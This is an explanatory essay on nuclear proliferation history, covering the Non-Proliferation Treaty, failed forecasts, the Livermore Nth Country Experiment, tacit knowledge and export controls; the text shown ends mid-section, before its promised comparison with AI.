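# Why so few states built nuclear weapons: the Nth Country Experiment, monitoring, and the comparison with AI

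## What does it take to build a nuclear weapon, and how many states have tried?

Nuclear proliferation is the acquisition of nuclear weapons by states that did not have them. The United States tested the first weapon in 1945 and dropped two on Japan within weeks. The Soviet Union tested in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. India followed in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, according to Wellerstein's *Proliferation, Nuclear*. Two more states built weapons without openly testing one: Israel in the 1960s and South Africa in the 1980s.

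Only ten states have built nuclear weapons in eight decades, although the basic physics has been public for most of that time and many governments have been interested. Carl Robichaud points out in the magazine *Asterisk* that jet engines, radar and electronic computers, which also date from the 1940s, have spread throughout the world.

### The parts of a weapons programme

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from a chain reaction in which atomic nuclei split and release neutrons, which split more nuclei. To build one, a government must decide to do so and stick to that decision for years. It needs fissile material that can sustain the chain reaction, either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. It also needs a design, and the workshops and skilled people to turn the design and material into a working device. Finally, it needs an aircraft or missile to deliver the weapon.

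Some of these parts are much harder than others. Designing a weapon proved easier than many had assumed. Between 1964 and 1967, three young physicists at a US weapons laboratory used open sources to produce a design that the laboratory judged credible. Delivery can start modestly. In 1963, US analysts expected China to rely at first on about fifteen antiquated bombers and two newer jets. The same analysts, in the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), estimated that a minimal programme, producing one or two simple bombs a year, would cost $140 million to $180 million up to the first test. A sizeable force cost far more. France had by then spent $2.5 billion on its nuclear programme, at least two-thirds of it for military purposes.

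Producing fissile material is the largest part of the work, and the part that outsiders can most easily see. Neither plutonium nor enriched uranium occurs naturally in a usable form, so a state has to make it in industrial plants that need uranium, a trained workforce, specialised equipment and often a great deal of electricity. A design team can work in an office, but making plutonium requires a reactor and a chemical plant. Before the 1963 estimate, US analysts identified such a site in photographs of China, highly secure and apparently built for plutonium. US intelligence still misjudged the programme. It expected China's first test to use plutonium and thought that enriched uranium would not be ready before 1966, but the test, in October 1964, used enriched uranium (Yusuf 2009, *Predicting Proliferation*).

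Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the lighter form of uranium that a uranium weapon depends on. Natural uranium contains only a little of it and is almost all uranium-238. The two forms are nearly identical chemically, so the usual plants separate them by their slight difference in weight. Early plants pumped uranium gas repeatedly through porous barriers, a method that made sense only on a huge scale. In 1974 only the five established nuclear powers had such plants, according to the CIA's *Prospects for Further Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1974), and a French-led consortium was about to spend $2 billion on another. Gas centrifuges, which spin the gas at high speed, do the same job in smaller buildings and have since become the standard method. The technology that can make weapons material also makes commercial reactor fuel, since most power reactors run on uranium with a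 moderately raised share of uranium-235. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were building centrifuge plants in 1974 to sell uranium enriched for reactors.

Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons, and the used fuel also contains leftover uranium and highly radioactive waste. Reprocessing separates the plutonium chemically. Power companies have also wanted reprocessing, because plutonium can go back into a reactor as fuel. The 1974 estimate counted 53 reactors capable of producing plutonium in sixteen countries outside the five nuclear powers, and projected about 157 in 24 countries by 1980. Analysts had noticed in 1963 that the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme look almost exactly like a peaceful nuclear programme.

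### The treaty and the agency

Governments knew that civilian and military nuclear technology overlapped, but they spread the civilian technology anyway. Under the Atoms for Peace programme, which began in 1953, the United States shared civilian nuclear facilities with other countries to gain influence. By the mid-1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit the number of states with nuclear weapons without giving up the civilian trade, which led to the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT).

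The treaty is a bargain between two classes of member. States that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to help others get them, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in exchange could expect cooperation on peaceful nuclear technology. These members declare their nuclear material and facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verify that the material stays in peaceful use. In 2023, the founders of OpenAI argued that the most advanced AI would eventually need something like an IAEA.

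The Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak in its first years. Robichaud compares it to a white picket fence, more a signal than a barrier. France and China did not join, nor did Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, which were among the states that most needed watching. Membership is now nearly universal, with 191 signatories. But the treaty still lets members enrich uranium and reprocess fuel if they declare the work and its purpose is peaceful, so a state can come very close to a weapon without breaking the rules.

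### Counting the states that tried

How many states tried depends on what counts as trying. The usual reference, Bleek's *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?* (2017), traces each country's nuclear choices from the late 1930s onwards and sorts them into stages. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024) builds on that work and defines the stages. A state explores, or considers, nuclear weapons when its leaders look into whether getting them is possible and desirable, or when it expands its nuclear capabilities without a dedicated weapons programme. It pursues them when it runs an active programme to acquire them or to be able to build them on short notice. It has acquired them once it has a nuclear explosive that it can deliver. A test alone is not enough, and none is required, so Israel and South Africa count.

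Under this scheme, 31 states explored nuclear weapons, 16 or 17 launched programmes, and 10 acquired weapons. The middle figure is uncertain because one of the paper's two publishers, Harvard's Belfer Center, gives 17, while the other, the James Martin Center, gives 16 in its summary of Bleek. Gudbergsdottir also gives 16 in a news story from Bleek's own institute.

The difference of one hardly matters for most purposes, because on either count 21 states considered nuclear weapons and never got them. About two-thirds of those, fourteen or fifteen, never started a dedicated programme, and the other six or seven started one but did not finish. Around six in ten of the states that started a programme ended up with weapons. Most of the states that gave up did so early, before they had put serious money or people into a bomb. If anything, the figures understate how many stopped early, since they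 cover only known cases, and a government that quietly considered a bomb and dropped the idea may have left little evidence.

Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. A tenth, South Africa, ended its programme in 1989 and took apart its six weapons. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons* describes it as the only state that has dismantled its whole arsenal. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had nuclear weapons on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up, but they are not among the ten because they never had operational control of the weapons.

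The number of nuclear states has grown slowly and is now as high as it has ever been, but fewer other states are considering or pursuing weapons. In the late 1970s, more than a dozen were doing so. In recent years, by the same account, Syria has considered them and only Iran has pursued them.

### What the forecasters expected

In the early 1960s, few experts expected the number of nuclear states to stay so small. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that every country able to make atomic weapons had so far chosen to do so. He was probably wrong even then, because two other British writers, Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, judged in 1962 that Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957 and that opinion there was hostile to the idea. Still, Yusuf, who surveyed six decades of forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons, found that an overwhelming majority of the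 early studies, both secret and academic, treated further spread as inevitable.

President Kennedy gave the best-known warning at a news conference on 21 March 1963. TIME's *Week of Mar. 29, 1963* quotes him as "haunted by the feeling" that by 1970 there might be ten nuclear powers instead of four. He said there might be 15 to 25 in the 1970s. There were six by 1970, counting Israel, whose weapons were secret.

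Kennedy's public warning of 15 to 25 nuclear states drew on a secret study that Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had sent him a month before. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy 2004) reproduces the study's country table, and the study made distinctions that Kennedy's figure left out. McNamara named eight states that might acquire weapons by 1973 and thought many more could follow as costs fell, but he also graded how much each country wanted them. Canada could test within one to two years, sooner than any other country without weapons except China, but its motivation was "very low". Japan's was also very low and India's was low, though much depended on China in both cases. Only China and France, which already had the bomb, rated "high".

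The intelligence agencies produced their own list that June, with Canada and Italy in place of McNamara's Australia and South Africa. The names stayed secret for decades, and Lavoy presumed that they matched McNamara's, but a fuller version that the CIA released in 2026 shows the difference. The agencies believed that only China had started a weapons programme, and they expected Israel to try within several years unless outside pressure deterred it. They also concluded that political and military considerations would probably matter more than national wealth or technical skill.

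India's test in May 1974 brought a second wave of alarm. India called the device a peaceful nuclear explosive, but a developing country outside both Cold War alliances had built it. The CIA's *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (1975) named ten "threshold states" that could conceivably have nuclear explosives by 1985, and argued that materials and technology were already too widely available for safeguards to work. The paper was an essay by one office, explicitly not an official CIA position, and it did not claim that all ten states would get nuclear explosives, although later writers often cite the list as the agency's prediction.

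| Forecast | States named | Those that acquired weapons |
|---|---|---|
| McNamara, February 1963: might acquire weapons by 1973 | Australia, China, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, South Africa, Sweden | China, India, Israel, South Africa |
| US intelligence agencies, June 1963: able to do so within a decade | Canada, China, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Sweden, West Germany | China, India, Israel |
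| CIA study, December 1975: could have explosives by 1985 | Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Libya, Pakistan, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Taiwan | Pakistan, South Africa |

Even the correct predictions in the right-hand column make the forecasts look slightly more accurate than they were, because several came true late. Of the countries on McNamara's list, only China and Israel had weapons by his date of 1973. North Korea, the most recent state to acquire them, is on none of the three lists.

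Yusuf attributes the early pessimism partly to a habit of assuming that technology drove proliferation and neglecting whether states wanted weapons. That describes Healey, and also a 1960 study by the National Planning Association, a private US research group, which used measures of industrial and technical capacity to conclude that twelve countries could have plutonium weapons in five years. It applies less to the intelligence agencies, which had said in 1963 that politics would matter more. In 1974 they wrote that West Germany, Sweden, Canada and Italy could all have built a device more easily than India or Israel, but had refrained. The same analysts also gave Argentina an even chance of going nuclear unless strong international pressure stopped the spread elsewhere, and thought Taiwan was probably on its way to a weapon, but neither country got one.

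The forecasts may also have failed because governments acted on them to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Kennedy forecast ten nuclear powers "unless we are successful," and he was arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests. After China's test, a US government committee advised that a major American effort could halt or slow the spread, in the *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation* (Office of the Historian).

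By September 1985 the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates US intelligence estimates, was remarking that despite decades of alarms, no state had openly joined the nuclear powers since China in 1964, India's "peaceful" explosion aside. Analysts still disagree about who deserves the credit. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, credits the United States and the international community with relative success at preventing the spread. Robichaud mainly credits the states themselves, the vast majority of which, he thinks, weighed the advantages and drawbacks of a bomb and decided against it. We cannot tell from the counts alone how many of the 21 states that explored nuclear weapons but never acquired them were unable to build one, how many gave way to outside pressure, and how many chose not to.

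## What did the Nth Country Experiment show?

During the 1950s, US intelligence analysts asked which country would be the fourth to get nuclear weapons. After France became the fourth in 1960, they began to speak of the "Nth country problem", where N stood for however many more states might follow. The National Security Archive (2025), a private group that obtains and publishes US government records, says the phrase reflected a worry that more nuclear states would make the world less stable and reduce US influence.

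Doty (1960), in *The Role of Smaller Powers*, defined an Nth country as any nation that could get nuclear weapons by its own efforts. He named twenty, including Belgium, Hungary and Switzerland, and expected at least six more to qualify within a decade. Of the twenty, only France, China and India ever built nuclear weapons.

Such lists depended partly on a guess about how hard it was to design a bomb without access to secrets. Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969) recalled in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* a widespread belief after the war that the bomb had a secret that someone could pass to another country on a few pieces of paper. They wrote that most technical people thought knowledge and understanding were much harder to transfer. But nobody had investigated very thoroughly the minimum a country needed to design a weapon for itself.

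The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, ran the experiment. Newspapers and magazines have mistakenly credited it to the US Army or the Pentagon. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) corrected the Guardian for making this mistake. Historians still know little about why the laboratory's managers sponsored the project.

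### Three physicists and their rules

Livermore began the experiment in May 1964 with two young physicists on one-year research appointments, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who agreed to work on it half-time. Robert Selden, an Army officer assigned to the laboratory, joined them full-time in March 1965. All three had finished their doctorates in 1964, in fields not closely related to weapons. Dobson had worked on a form of radioactive decay, Pipkorn on solids under high pressure, and Selden on liquid helium.

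Selden had taken a one-semester course in nuclear physics from a professor who had worked at Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that built the first bombs, and Dobson had picked up some of the subject on his own. *No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003), a magazine article that helped make the experiment famous, therefore goes a little too far in introducing them as having "no nuclear knowledge". But the laboratory that ran the experiment did want novices. Selden remembered trying hard in his job interview to show off what little he knew, and being puzzled that the interviewer did not seem to mind.

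*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) reprints the rules, which called for a credible design with a "militarily significant yield" (yield is the energy a weapon releases). Nobody gave the team a number for the yield. The memorandum only suggested that they imagine a weapon that would noticeably affect a small nation's foreign relations if the nation built a few.

The team could use any unclassified source they recorded, but no classified information. They could discuss the substance of their work with the laboratory only in writing. A committee of senior staff received their requests and played the part of the Nth country's own laboratories. Using only published techniques, it arranged calculations on Livermore's computers and answered questions about experiments. It gave the team the results of the calculations but not the computer programs.

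The team and the committee communicated in writing so that raised eyebrows and surprised expressions, which Dobson and colleagues called well-known security leaks, would not give anything away. The committee also tried to answer only what the team had asked. James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who handled the technical correspondence, compared the committee to a New Englander who is asked by a tourist whether this road goes to Boston and says yes, without mentioning that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

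The isolation was imperfect because the team worked inside a weapons laboratory. US law makes nuclear weapons design information secret as soon as someone works it out, so the three needed security clearances to produce their own notes. Livermore was a convenient place to keep those notes safe. Dobson and Selden later listed every possible leak they could remember. Selden once heard a colleague next door say "detonation" and left the room. All three attended a family lecture on the laboratory's weapons, where the speaker said he would try to say nothing useful to any Nth country in the audience. They also speculated about an odd paperweight on a colleague's desk, which they admitted they probably would not have done anywhere else.

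None of the incidents the government has released looks like a serious breach. The laboratory setting may have helped the team indirectly by making it clearer which questions were worth asking. An encounter outside the laboratory also gave Selden some confidence that he could pass as a bomb designer, but its details remain secret.

### Three years, mostly part-time

The team expected to finish in a year and took almost three. By December 1965 they had a first complete design. They thought some further calculations would take a month or two, but these led them to a much deeper understanding of the problem and took most of another year. They wrote in the report that Frank edited that they would have handed in a design at the earlier level if they had known how long it would take.

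Some of the delay came from the experiment itself. In the first year and a half, the designers mostly worked separately and sometimes duplicated each other's work. They put off asking the committee some questions, and never asked others, because they did not want to look foolish in front of senior staff. Writing requests that nobody could misunderstand also took time. Frank thought they had missed something vital by never having to explain and defend their ideas to a larger group of equally talented colleagues.

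They spent about three person-years in total. Pipkorn stopped working on the project around the end of 1965, so two people did the later work. Dobson and colleagues attributed almost half of the total to the final report and other documentation. In an earlier account, the designers put the main report at only half a person-year and said that writing it had improved their understanding. The design itself therefore took between one and a half and two and a half person-years.

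The designers submitted their final design in September 1966. On 10 April 1967 the laboratory held a hypothetical test, in which it told them to assume that the bomb had exploded and gave them results. The committee celebrated "N = 6" with a small party, as China had been the fifth country to build nuclear weapons, and baked a cake with the words "Welcome to the Club".

Dobson and Selden then briefed the Atomic Energy Commission, the CIA, the State Department and others on the experiment, in the style of a television news programme with two presenters. Frank asked the audiences not to reveal anything classified in their questions, because Livermore wanted to keep the two men from learning classified information. The last briefings, in the summer of 1968, were for the weapons laboratories. That September, Livermore's staff finally discussed the work with them openly. Selden joined Livermore's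 weapons designers, and Dobson left to teach physics.

### The harder of two approaches

Early on, the team had to choose between a uranium weapon like the one dropped on Hiroshima and a plutonium weapon like the one dropped on Nagasaki. An imaginary Nth Country Treasury had told them that it could afford to produce only one of the two materials. Uranium would have made the design easier, but they chose plutonium because they thought it would make a more efficient weapon with more promise for later development. They said they were also drawn to the more sophisticated and challenging problem.

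Two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, questioned this choice in a critique that Frank printed with the design. They wrote that scientists naturally prefer an interesting problem, but a government might care more about quick results. The team had also argued that plutonium production would give the country useful experience with reactors. Eby and Germain doubted that anyone would ask weapons scientists to make decisions about the national economy.

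The designers said they could have finished a uranium weapon much sooner, so three person-years is not the minimum for designing a nuclear weapon. But a government choosing between uranium and plutonium would also have had to produce the material, and uranium enrichment plants were still enormous in the 1960s. The experiment's rules didn't require the designers to weigh the difficulty of designing a weapon against the difficulty of producing its material.

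### Would it have worked?

For decades, the best-known evidence that the design would have worked was a remark by Frank. Dobson recalled that after the last briefing at Livermore, Frank told him and Selden that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Dobson gave this account in 2003, when Stober and Oliver Burkeman of the Guardian interviewed him and Selden, according to the National Security Archive.

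This memory was more than thirty years old, and it does not fully match the documents. Dobson and Selden remembered learning only then whether the design could work, but both laboratory reports record that they received the results of the hypothetical test in 1967, before the tour. Perhaps they received simulated measurements without being told whether the design would work. The passages that might settle this are still secret.

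A State Department notice from the time also describes a success. In *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, Fulton (1967) invited colleagues to a briefing on 13 December and told them that three physicists, working part-time and without classified information, had produced a "workable" design in about three years. He had heard the briefing a couple of weeks earlier. His notice is good evidence of what the laboratory was telling Washington, but it repeats the laboratory's judgement and isn't an independent assessment.

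The case for doubt comes mainly from the uncensored parts of Eby and Germain's critique. They recalculated the design's performance with Livermore's own computer programs, which the team did not have, and their results disagreed with two of the team's numbers. The censored text does not show whether the laboratory's numbers were higher or lower. In one passage, Eby and Germain also noted that the team had little firm information about one property of the device and that the result was extremely sensitive to some factor. They concluded that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted.

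Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, drew on these fragments to argue that there was no evidence the design was a success, though nobody could be sure it was a failure. He said people should stop citing the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design. American and Soviet designers trusted their weapons because they had checked their methods against thousands of test explosions, while the experiment's three beginners had no such tests to check theirs against. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons, and Wellerstein's hunch was that the beginners' device would have yielded a few kilotons at most, if it had worked at all.

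In January 2025 the National Security Archive published a newly declassified report on the briefings that weakens part of Wellerstein's case. He had observed that, in the summary report, only the designers seemed to think the weapon would work. In the newly released report, Frank tells his audiences that the experiment was successful and that this fact is not classified. Frank had worked on the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile, so he was well placed to judge. But he had also helped to run the experiment, and he was the source of the remark that Dobson remembered. Nearly all the evidence of success comes from Frank or the laboratory's briefings.

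The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Eby and Germain objected to the team's confidence in its predicted yield, but a weapon can miss its predicted yield by a wide margin and still destroy a city. The phrase "the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima" is also loose enough to cover a yield of a few kilotons, the most that Wellerstein thought likely. The device would probably have exploded, but the designers could not have known how powerful the explosion would be.

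That uncertainty would matter less to a government that could test its bomb. The designers complained that submitting a final design on paper was in one way harder than preparing for a real test, because they would have learned from building the device and could have made changes. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, had imagined a newcomer testing ten or fifteen times and ending with a weapon two or three times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. A state that wanted to keep its bomb secret, or could use its scarce material only once, would have more reason to worry about Eby and Germain's objection.

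Much of the record is still withheld. The Energy Department released part of the summary report in 1995, after a request from the National Security Archive, but withheld the bibliography, most of the design and most of the critique. Frank's preface summarises the conclusions in two statements, and the censors removed both. The briefing report released in 2025 lists up to 97 questions, but few of the answers are legible. One missing answer is what the designers would now tell their spies to steal. The Archive has appealed, partly because the department may have withheld information from the 2025 release that it had already made public in 1995.

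### Could any three physicists have done it?

Frank did not think so. When someone asked him at a briefing, he said that Livermore hired physicists selectively and was stricter still in choosing postdoctoral researchers, who had to show that they could do independent research. He placed the three in the top quartile of American physics PhDs.

This caution is useful, but it does not rule out many countries. A government that wanted a bomb would look for good physicists, and most of the states on the forecasters' lists had some. It could also hire more than three and let them talk to engineers. The designers thought a real Nth country would find out much more than they had about what went on at Livermore.

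The team also had advantages, including computers and a willing support staff at one of the best-equipped laboratories in the world. Unlike the wartime designers at Los Alamos, they could read two decades of published work on explosives, reactors and nuclear physics. They also knew that a bomb was possible. Burr recalls that General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime project, testified in 1945 that "the big secret" was that "the thing went off".

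The experiment tested a single, carefully chosen team, and nobody repeated it with weaker physicists or without Livermore's computers. It therefore can't support the conclusion of Nautilus' popular account, *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could design a nuclear weapon. At the other extreme, the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), written before the latest release, treats the outcome as undetermined. The laboratory's verdict has since become public, without the evidence for it.

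In the 1970s, students tried something similar without the backing of a laboratory. John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, set out to show that an ordinary physics student could design an atomic bomb from public sources. Lange recalls in *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, a column in the university's alumni magazine, that the physicist Freeman Dyson gave the paper an A and that it drew heavy publicity. Phillips refused French and Pakistani callers who asked for copies. People on campus argued for months about whether the design would work.

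Phillips's paper was more a demonstration than an experiment. Dyson could judge whether his design was plausible, but the reviewers of the Livermore design had the programs that the United States used for its own weapons, and even they were uncertain about the design's yield. Wellerstein notes that critics objected to both Phillips's design and another by Dimitri Rotow because an amateur could not be confident that either would perform as planned.

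The students were also concerned about a different danger, nuclear terrorism. Theodore Taylor, a former weapons designer, had been warning that terrorists might steal nuclear material and could do terrible harm with a bomb far too weak to interest an army. Phillips publicised how little protection secrecy gave because he wanted to prove Taylor's point and get the government to guard plutonium better.

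### Beyond the drawing board

Frank and his colleagues recognised that a country wanting a small stockpile faced two major technical problems, making the nuclear material and designing the weapon. The Livermore experiment studied only the second. Under one of its rules, the designers had to assume that any material could be made into any shape, which also excluded manufacturing and purchasing. According to the National Security Archive, the finished plans apparently had enough detail for a machine shop to work from, and described a weapon too big for a missile but small enough for an aeroplane or a truck. No machine shop ever tried to build it, and the experiment hardly tested the skills that people learn by practice and cannot get from documents, which the next section discusses.

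An appendix to the summary report, by C. R. Henry, gives some idea of what the rest would have involved. Henry estimated the cost of facilities that could make five to ten weapons a year. Frank printed the estimate, though the government has removed some of its figures. The weapons complex would have about ten cheap buildings on thirty or forty acres, inside an existing munitions site, and a staff of about 400. To save money, Henry assumed that the country would buy whatever the world market offered, and he accepted working practices that did not always meet American safety standards.

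Even so, Henry found that producing the plutonium was the main expense. The reactor and the plants to process uranium and plutonium would cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run. They would employ several hundred more people and use 100 tons of uranium a year. He expected the plutonium supply to limit the rate of all the other work, so that the weapons complex would usually need only one shift a day.

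His $60 million was a rough figure, based on the published prices of several power reactors, including one for Pakistan, and on a government study of plutonium production. He did not estimate how long construction would take. But better figures would probably still show that production takes far more effort than design. Three people, two of them part-time, had produced the design, while making weapons from it would take many hundreds of people working for years at large industrial sites.

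The experiment did not address how to hide those sites. It also ignored political problems, including the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which governments were negotiating while Dobson and Selden toured Washington. The imaginary country's treasury intervened once, to insist on a single fissile material. The scenario did not include inspectors, foreign satellites, an ally threatening to withdraw its protection, or ministers who were unsure whether they wanted a bomb.

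## If a design was within reach, what held weapons programmes back?

As the knowledge needed for nuclear weapons spread, the states that wanted them became worse at building them. In *Botching the Bomb*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans (2012) compared all the dedicated weapons projects since the 1940s, meaning those that a country's top leaders had clearly committed to. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Ten more countries had started projects since 1970 when he wrote. Only three of them had built a bomb, after about seventeen years on average, while six had given up and Iran's project was still undecided.

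The three late successes were Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. With so few cases, one very slow project can add years to the average. The list also depends on judgements about what counts as a project. Hymans mostly followed an earlier list by the scholars Singh and Way, but dropped Argentina because his own research convinced him that it never had a weapons project. Keeping Argentina would have added another late failure, so dropping it did not help his argument.

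The pioneers fared better than the latecomers, the opposite of what we would expect if difficult technology were the main obstacle. Lack of money does not explain this pattern either. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), Hymans reported that average income per head at the start of the projects, in 1990 dollars, was $3,773 for the states that succeeded and $5,520 for those that failed.

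The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, the dividing year, which suggests that it played a part. Hymans gives it only limited credit, because inspections and export controls were weak until the early 1990s, and by then projects had been going badly for twenty years. This is a good argument that inspectors didn't make the projects fail, but the treaty may still have influenced which states started one. If capable states that held back, such as West Germany and Sweden, had launched projects after 1970, the later record would probably look much better.

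Part of the slowdown therefore comes from a change in which countries were trying to build weapons. Hymans starts from the same fact, that most early projects were in developed countries and most later ones in developing countries. He then has to explain why the later projects did so badly, even when they had plenty of money and could buy equipment abroad.

### Skill that documents do not convey

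One explanation is that nobody can write down everything a bomb-maker needs to know. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that building nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and from others who have the skill. Their everyday example is riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a list of instructions. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of the opposite, explicit knowledge, as information that people can put into "words or symbols" and therefore store and copy.

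The wartime physicists underestimated how much of this skill they would need. Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, saying the bomb would be too easy to design. The laboratory eventually had several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had not taken seriously. MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* recounts this history and describes what happened when other countries tried to copy the bomb.

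In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers set out to copy it. They included some of the best physicists in Europe, and Stalin gave their work the highest priority, but they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also tried to copy the bomb, with the help of scientists who had worked on it. That also took longer than the original, and the British design differed significantly.

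The Soviet Union had to build an industry to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, so it is hard to tell how much of the four years went on relearning what the Americans knew. The pair's interviews with American weapons designers are more direct evidence. The designers insisted that even computer programs of up to a million lines could not replace human judgement, and only a few dozen people in the United States had full experience of the work.

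MacKenzie and Spinardi allowed that, despite the need for tacit knowledge, people prepared to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly, and they thought South Africa had to some extent done so. Tacit knowledge cannot explain the slowdown on its own. The Americans started with no experience of building a bomb, yet they finished faster than almost everyone who followed. Learning by doing adds time to every programme, but the people in later programmes seem to have learned more slowly.

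### Managing the scientists

Dennis's article in a CIA journal, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists what a country needs for nuclear weapons besides the will to build them. The list includes fissile material, physicists, chemists, money, and institutions that can manage a large construction project. Hymans thinks such institutions decided the outcome in most of the later cases.

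Hymans borrows two terms from the sociologist Max Weber. In a "legal-rational" state, rules and habits discourage politicians from interfering in technical decisions, so scientists and engineers can mostly run their own work. In a "neopatrimonial" state, the ruler holds power personally and can overturn any decision, so officials learn to avoid attention and blame each other. A ruler who badly wants a bomb will interfere more than one who is lukewarm, so in Hymans's account strong ambition can slow a project.

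Iraq is his clearest example. In the mid-1980s Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took control of the nuclear programme. He set scientists to compete with each other and made them repeat work that others had finished. In 1987 he asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge team, how long it would take to get a first machine running. Obeidi thought two years but said one, because he was afraid of displeasing Kamel. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and the expensive rotor, the part that spins, cracked in its first test. After ten years and about a billion dollars, Iraq had made no highly enriched uranium.

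How close Iraq came to building a bomb is still disputed, and the question cannot be settled because the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the work. The IAEA concluded in 1997 that, without the war, Iraq might have had a bomb made from its own material by 1994 at the earliest. Hymans thinks even that date is too early. Inspectors found large, well-equipped plants after the war, which shows that a shortage of equipment was not Iraq's main problem.

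China was poor and isolated, and Mao Zedong distrusted experts, but it tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting and three years ahead of schedule. Hymans credits this apparent exception to the project's leader, General Nie Rongzhen, who put professional skill above political loyalty and liked to say, "As a manager, I am a servant." If the project had only kept to its schedule, it would still have been under way when the Cultural Revolution began in 1966 and sent leading scientists to work on farms.

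The Chinese case supports Hymans on the value of good management, but it weakens the link he draws between a country's institutions and its bomb project. An observer who knew only how Mao governed would have predicted failure. Judging management by a project's results also risks hindsight bias. Pakistan and North Korea both built weapons without being models of good administration, so a badly run programme can still succeed. Hymans accepts this, arguing only that such programmes usually take much longer and fail much more often.

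Scientists can also hold a programme back by leaving. Yugoslavia's leader, Tito, ordered a bomb, and many young Yugoslavs had trained in Western nuclear laboratories. The training gave Yugoslavia the knowledge it wanted, but it also gave the trainees other options. According to Hymans, thousands of scientists and engineers then left for better careers abroad, including several of the people Tito had relied on. The physicist Ivan Supek became a prominent campaigner against nuclear weapons.

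Other scholars have found the same weakness in personal dictatorships. Montgomery (2025), in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, draws on several of them to conclude that such regimes seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than others but succeed less often. His sources include Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, whose book *Unclear Physics* (2016) examines why Iraq and Libya failed. He also cites her work on the lack of proper oversight, a different problem from Kamel's bullying. A ruler who has weakened his own ministries may have nobody who can tell him whether the scientists are making progress.

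### Controls on supply

Governments that exported nuclear technology also tried to limit what others could buy. In 1971 some of them began meeting as the Zangger Committee to decide which exports the Non-Proliferation Treaty covered. They drew up a list of nuclear materials and equipment that members would sell only if the buyer accepted IAEA inspections of them. France, a major exporter, had not joined the treaty and stayed out of the committee.

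The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which first met in 1975, included France. Histories usually present it as a response to India's 1974 test. But Myron Kratzer, a former senior nuclear official at the US State Department, told Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, that the main reason was Brazil, and that India's test mostly helped to conclude a discussion already under way. West Germany agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology as well as reactors. Kemp reports the conversation, which took place in 2011, more than thirty years after the events, in a chapter of *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), edited by Henry Sokolski.

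The early lists mostly covered goods made specially for nuclear use. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered how much Iraq had built in secret, and in 1992 the suppliers added a list of dual-use goods, such as machine tools that ordinary factories also buy. Hymans dates serious Western enforcement to the same period. In 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every member state to control exports that could help make weapons of mass destruction.

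Export controls therefore came too late to explain most of the slowdown. They may still have hindered badly organised programmes, because a refusal to sell matters more to a country that can't make its own equipment. Iraq, for instance, came to depend on foreign suppliers who, in Hymans's account, were unreliable and exploited it.

### Kemp's case against relying on controls

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp concluded that nearly every country can now make the equipment that matters most, the basic gas centrifuge of the 1960s, without foreign help. He also found that making it requires no materials that export controls could effectively block. He drew on the history of centrifuges in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British assessments.

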